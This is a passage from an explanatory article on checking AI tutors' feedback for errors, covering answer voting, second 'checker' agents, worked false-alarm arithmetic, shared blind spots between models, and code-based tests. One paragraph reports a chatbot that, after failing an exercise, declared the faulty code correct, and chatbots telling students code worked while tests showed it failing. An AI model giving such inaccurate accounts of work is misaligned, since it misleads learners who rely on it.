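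Before surveying students, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 each of 20 questions from a standard mechanics test 100 times. It was right 76% of the time. It always got 11 questions right and never got three others right, and on two of those three it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. Extra votes can't correct an error like that, and the agreement would make the wrong answer look certain. The researchers supplied the questions as screenshots and accepted only a letter as an answer, so the model might have done better with typed text and room to work through the problems.

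Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers. Voting can decide between x = 4 and x = 5, but ten hints about common denominators may all be worded differently without any being wrong. Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one, so voting makes more sense for preparing a bank of solutions before a course than for replying to a student in a live chat.

### A second agent that reads the draft

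Unlike a vote, a checking agent can examine explanations as well as final answers. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From First Draft to Final Insight*, tested a team of three agents on 208 quiz answers from a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University. All three used GPT-4o:

1. The first agent wrote feedback on the student's answer.
2. The second scored the feedback against a list of criteria, including whether it had judged the answer correctly, and a program turned the scores into suggestions.
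3. The third rewrote the feedback using those suggestions.

The researchers tried six ways of writing the first draft. Depending on the method, the judgment of the student's answer was correct in 82 to 93% of the drafts and 95 to 98% of the rewritten versions. Rewriting raised accuracy by 3.4 to 13.0 percentage points. The smallest gain was for the method with the most accurate drafts, and it could be due to chance (p = .07). A checking agent apparently helps most when the first drafts are less accurate.

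The second agent agreed with human coders about 92% of the time on whether a draft had judged the answer correctly. About 88% of the drafts were correct, so an agent that approved every draft would have agreed with the coders about 88% of the time. A model can detect missing praise more easily than a false statement, and the team was much better at improving the form of the feedback. The share of feedback that included criticism, praise, advice and encouragement to take charge of one's own learning rose from an average of 28% to 98%.

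*Dean of LLM Tutors* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in a checker designed to screen feedback on computer science assignments. The "dean" rates each message on 16 points, three of which concern errors: whether the message misstates the student's work, contradicts itself or contradicts known facts. The F1 score combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are real, and a perfect checker scores 1. With ordinary instructions, the models had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.70 on errors, while human coders averaged 0.95.

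Qian and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training reached the level of human experts. It did so on average across all 16 points, where it was right 79.8% of the time and the humans 78.3%, but on errors alone it was right 81.3% of the time and the humans 96.3%. The researchers then used it to screen feedback by ten tutor models, and it detected no errors in 200 messages by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since it is much less reliable than a person on errors, it may have missed some. The researchers haven't tested the model with students.

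A single agent with better instructions may achieve some of the same benefit. In a randomised test by Liu and colleagues, 200 college students each played the intended user of one of ten chatbots. Half of them used a version with additional instructions, including one to rely on available evidence and check its reasoning. Incorrect content appeared in 2.1% of conversations with this version, compared with 10.3% with the original. But the new version gave away answers too early slightly more often (9.8% compared with 6.0%). It also combined several changes, so it's unclear how much the instruction to check contributed. Still, designers should try better instructions before they pay for a second agent.

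### What gets past a checker

Suppose a tutor writes 2,000 messages and 7% of them are wrong, and a checking agent catches 80% of the wrong messages but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong messages | Sound messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 112 | 93 |
| Passed | 28 | 1,767 |
| Total | 140 | 1,860 |

Of the 1,795 messages that pass, 28 (1.6%) are wrong. The writer then redoes the 205 flagged messages. If 7% of the new versions are also wrong and nobody checks them, they add about 14 errors. The student therefore gets about 42 wrong messages (2.1%) instead of 140. The chance of seeing at least one error in 20 messages falls from 77% to about 35%.

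That is a large improvement, but nearly half of the flags are false alarms, and each one makes the student wait for an unnecessary rewrite. The share of false alarms rises as tutors make fewer errors. With an error rate of 1%, the same checker would catch 16 of 20 errors and wrongly flag 99 correct messages, so about six in seven flags would be false. The flags could still be useful as warnings to learners. In the first example, a flagged message has a 55% chance of being wrong, which gives learners a much better reason to check the textbook than a notice that appears on every reply.

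The 80% assumes that the checker can see the writer's errors. If both agents use the same model, some errors will come from misunderstandings they share. Suppose half of them do, and the checker catches only 20% of those and 80% of the rest. Its overall catch rate is then:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

It would miss 70 of the 140 errors instead of 28. On the two mechanics questions that GPT-5.1 answered identically 100 times, a second copy solving them independently would almost certainly agree with the first. Giving the second copy different instructions doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. A model from another developer may have different gaps, but models can share some gaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

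Checkers can also be too lenient or too strict. *TutorGym* (2025) tested four models from 2024 on individual steps of students' work. On a set of mathematics tutors, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 81% of correct steps but only 25% of wrong ones. GPT-4o caught 43% of the wrong steps but accepted only 28% of the correct ones. These models are old, and grading a student's step isn't quite the same as checking a tutor's message, but the results show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. As with human reviewers, developers need to plant known errors and count both how many the checker stops and how many sound messages it blocks.

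Giving the checker the correct solution helps it write responses but is less reliable for finding a student's mistake. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) found that one small model's responses were most factual when it had both the solution and a note on whether the student was right, although the judge was another model, GPT-5. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the error in a student's work even with a solution to compare it with.

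### Calculators and code tests

Ordinary code doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and it gives the same result every time. If a draft reply to the girl with the fraction problem includes 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6, a short program can confirm the sum faster than a checking agent could read the sentence. Designers should use code for any claim that code can test and the checking agent for the rest.

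Programming exercises often come with tests that can check a tutor's reply. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot repeatedly failed to solve an exercise and finally replied that the faulty code in the question was correct, so there was nothing to solve. Other students read that their code would work while the test program on the same screen showed it failing. An orchestrator could run the code first and hold back any reply that contradicts the result.

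The tests have to be correct, though. In a 2026 classroom study of introductory programming, Heickal and Lan found that the effect of giving students AI-generated test cases depended critically on whether the feedback was valid. Running each new test on a solution known to be correct would catch many incorrect tests before students spent time on them.

The errors in the Munich exam show the limits of such checks. A program that allowed for rounding would have accepted 0.3021 euros as equal to 30 cents. On the question about quartiles, a calculator that also used the old table would have missed the mistake, but a comparison with the lecturer's answer would have exposed it. The 30 messages about children in the household contained no faulty arithmetic, so a checker had to read the explanation and know that the variable meant yes or no.
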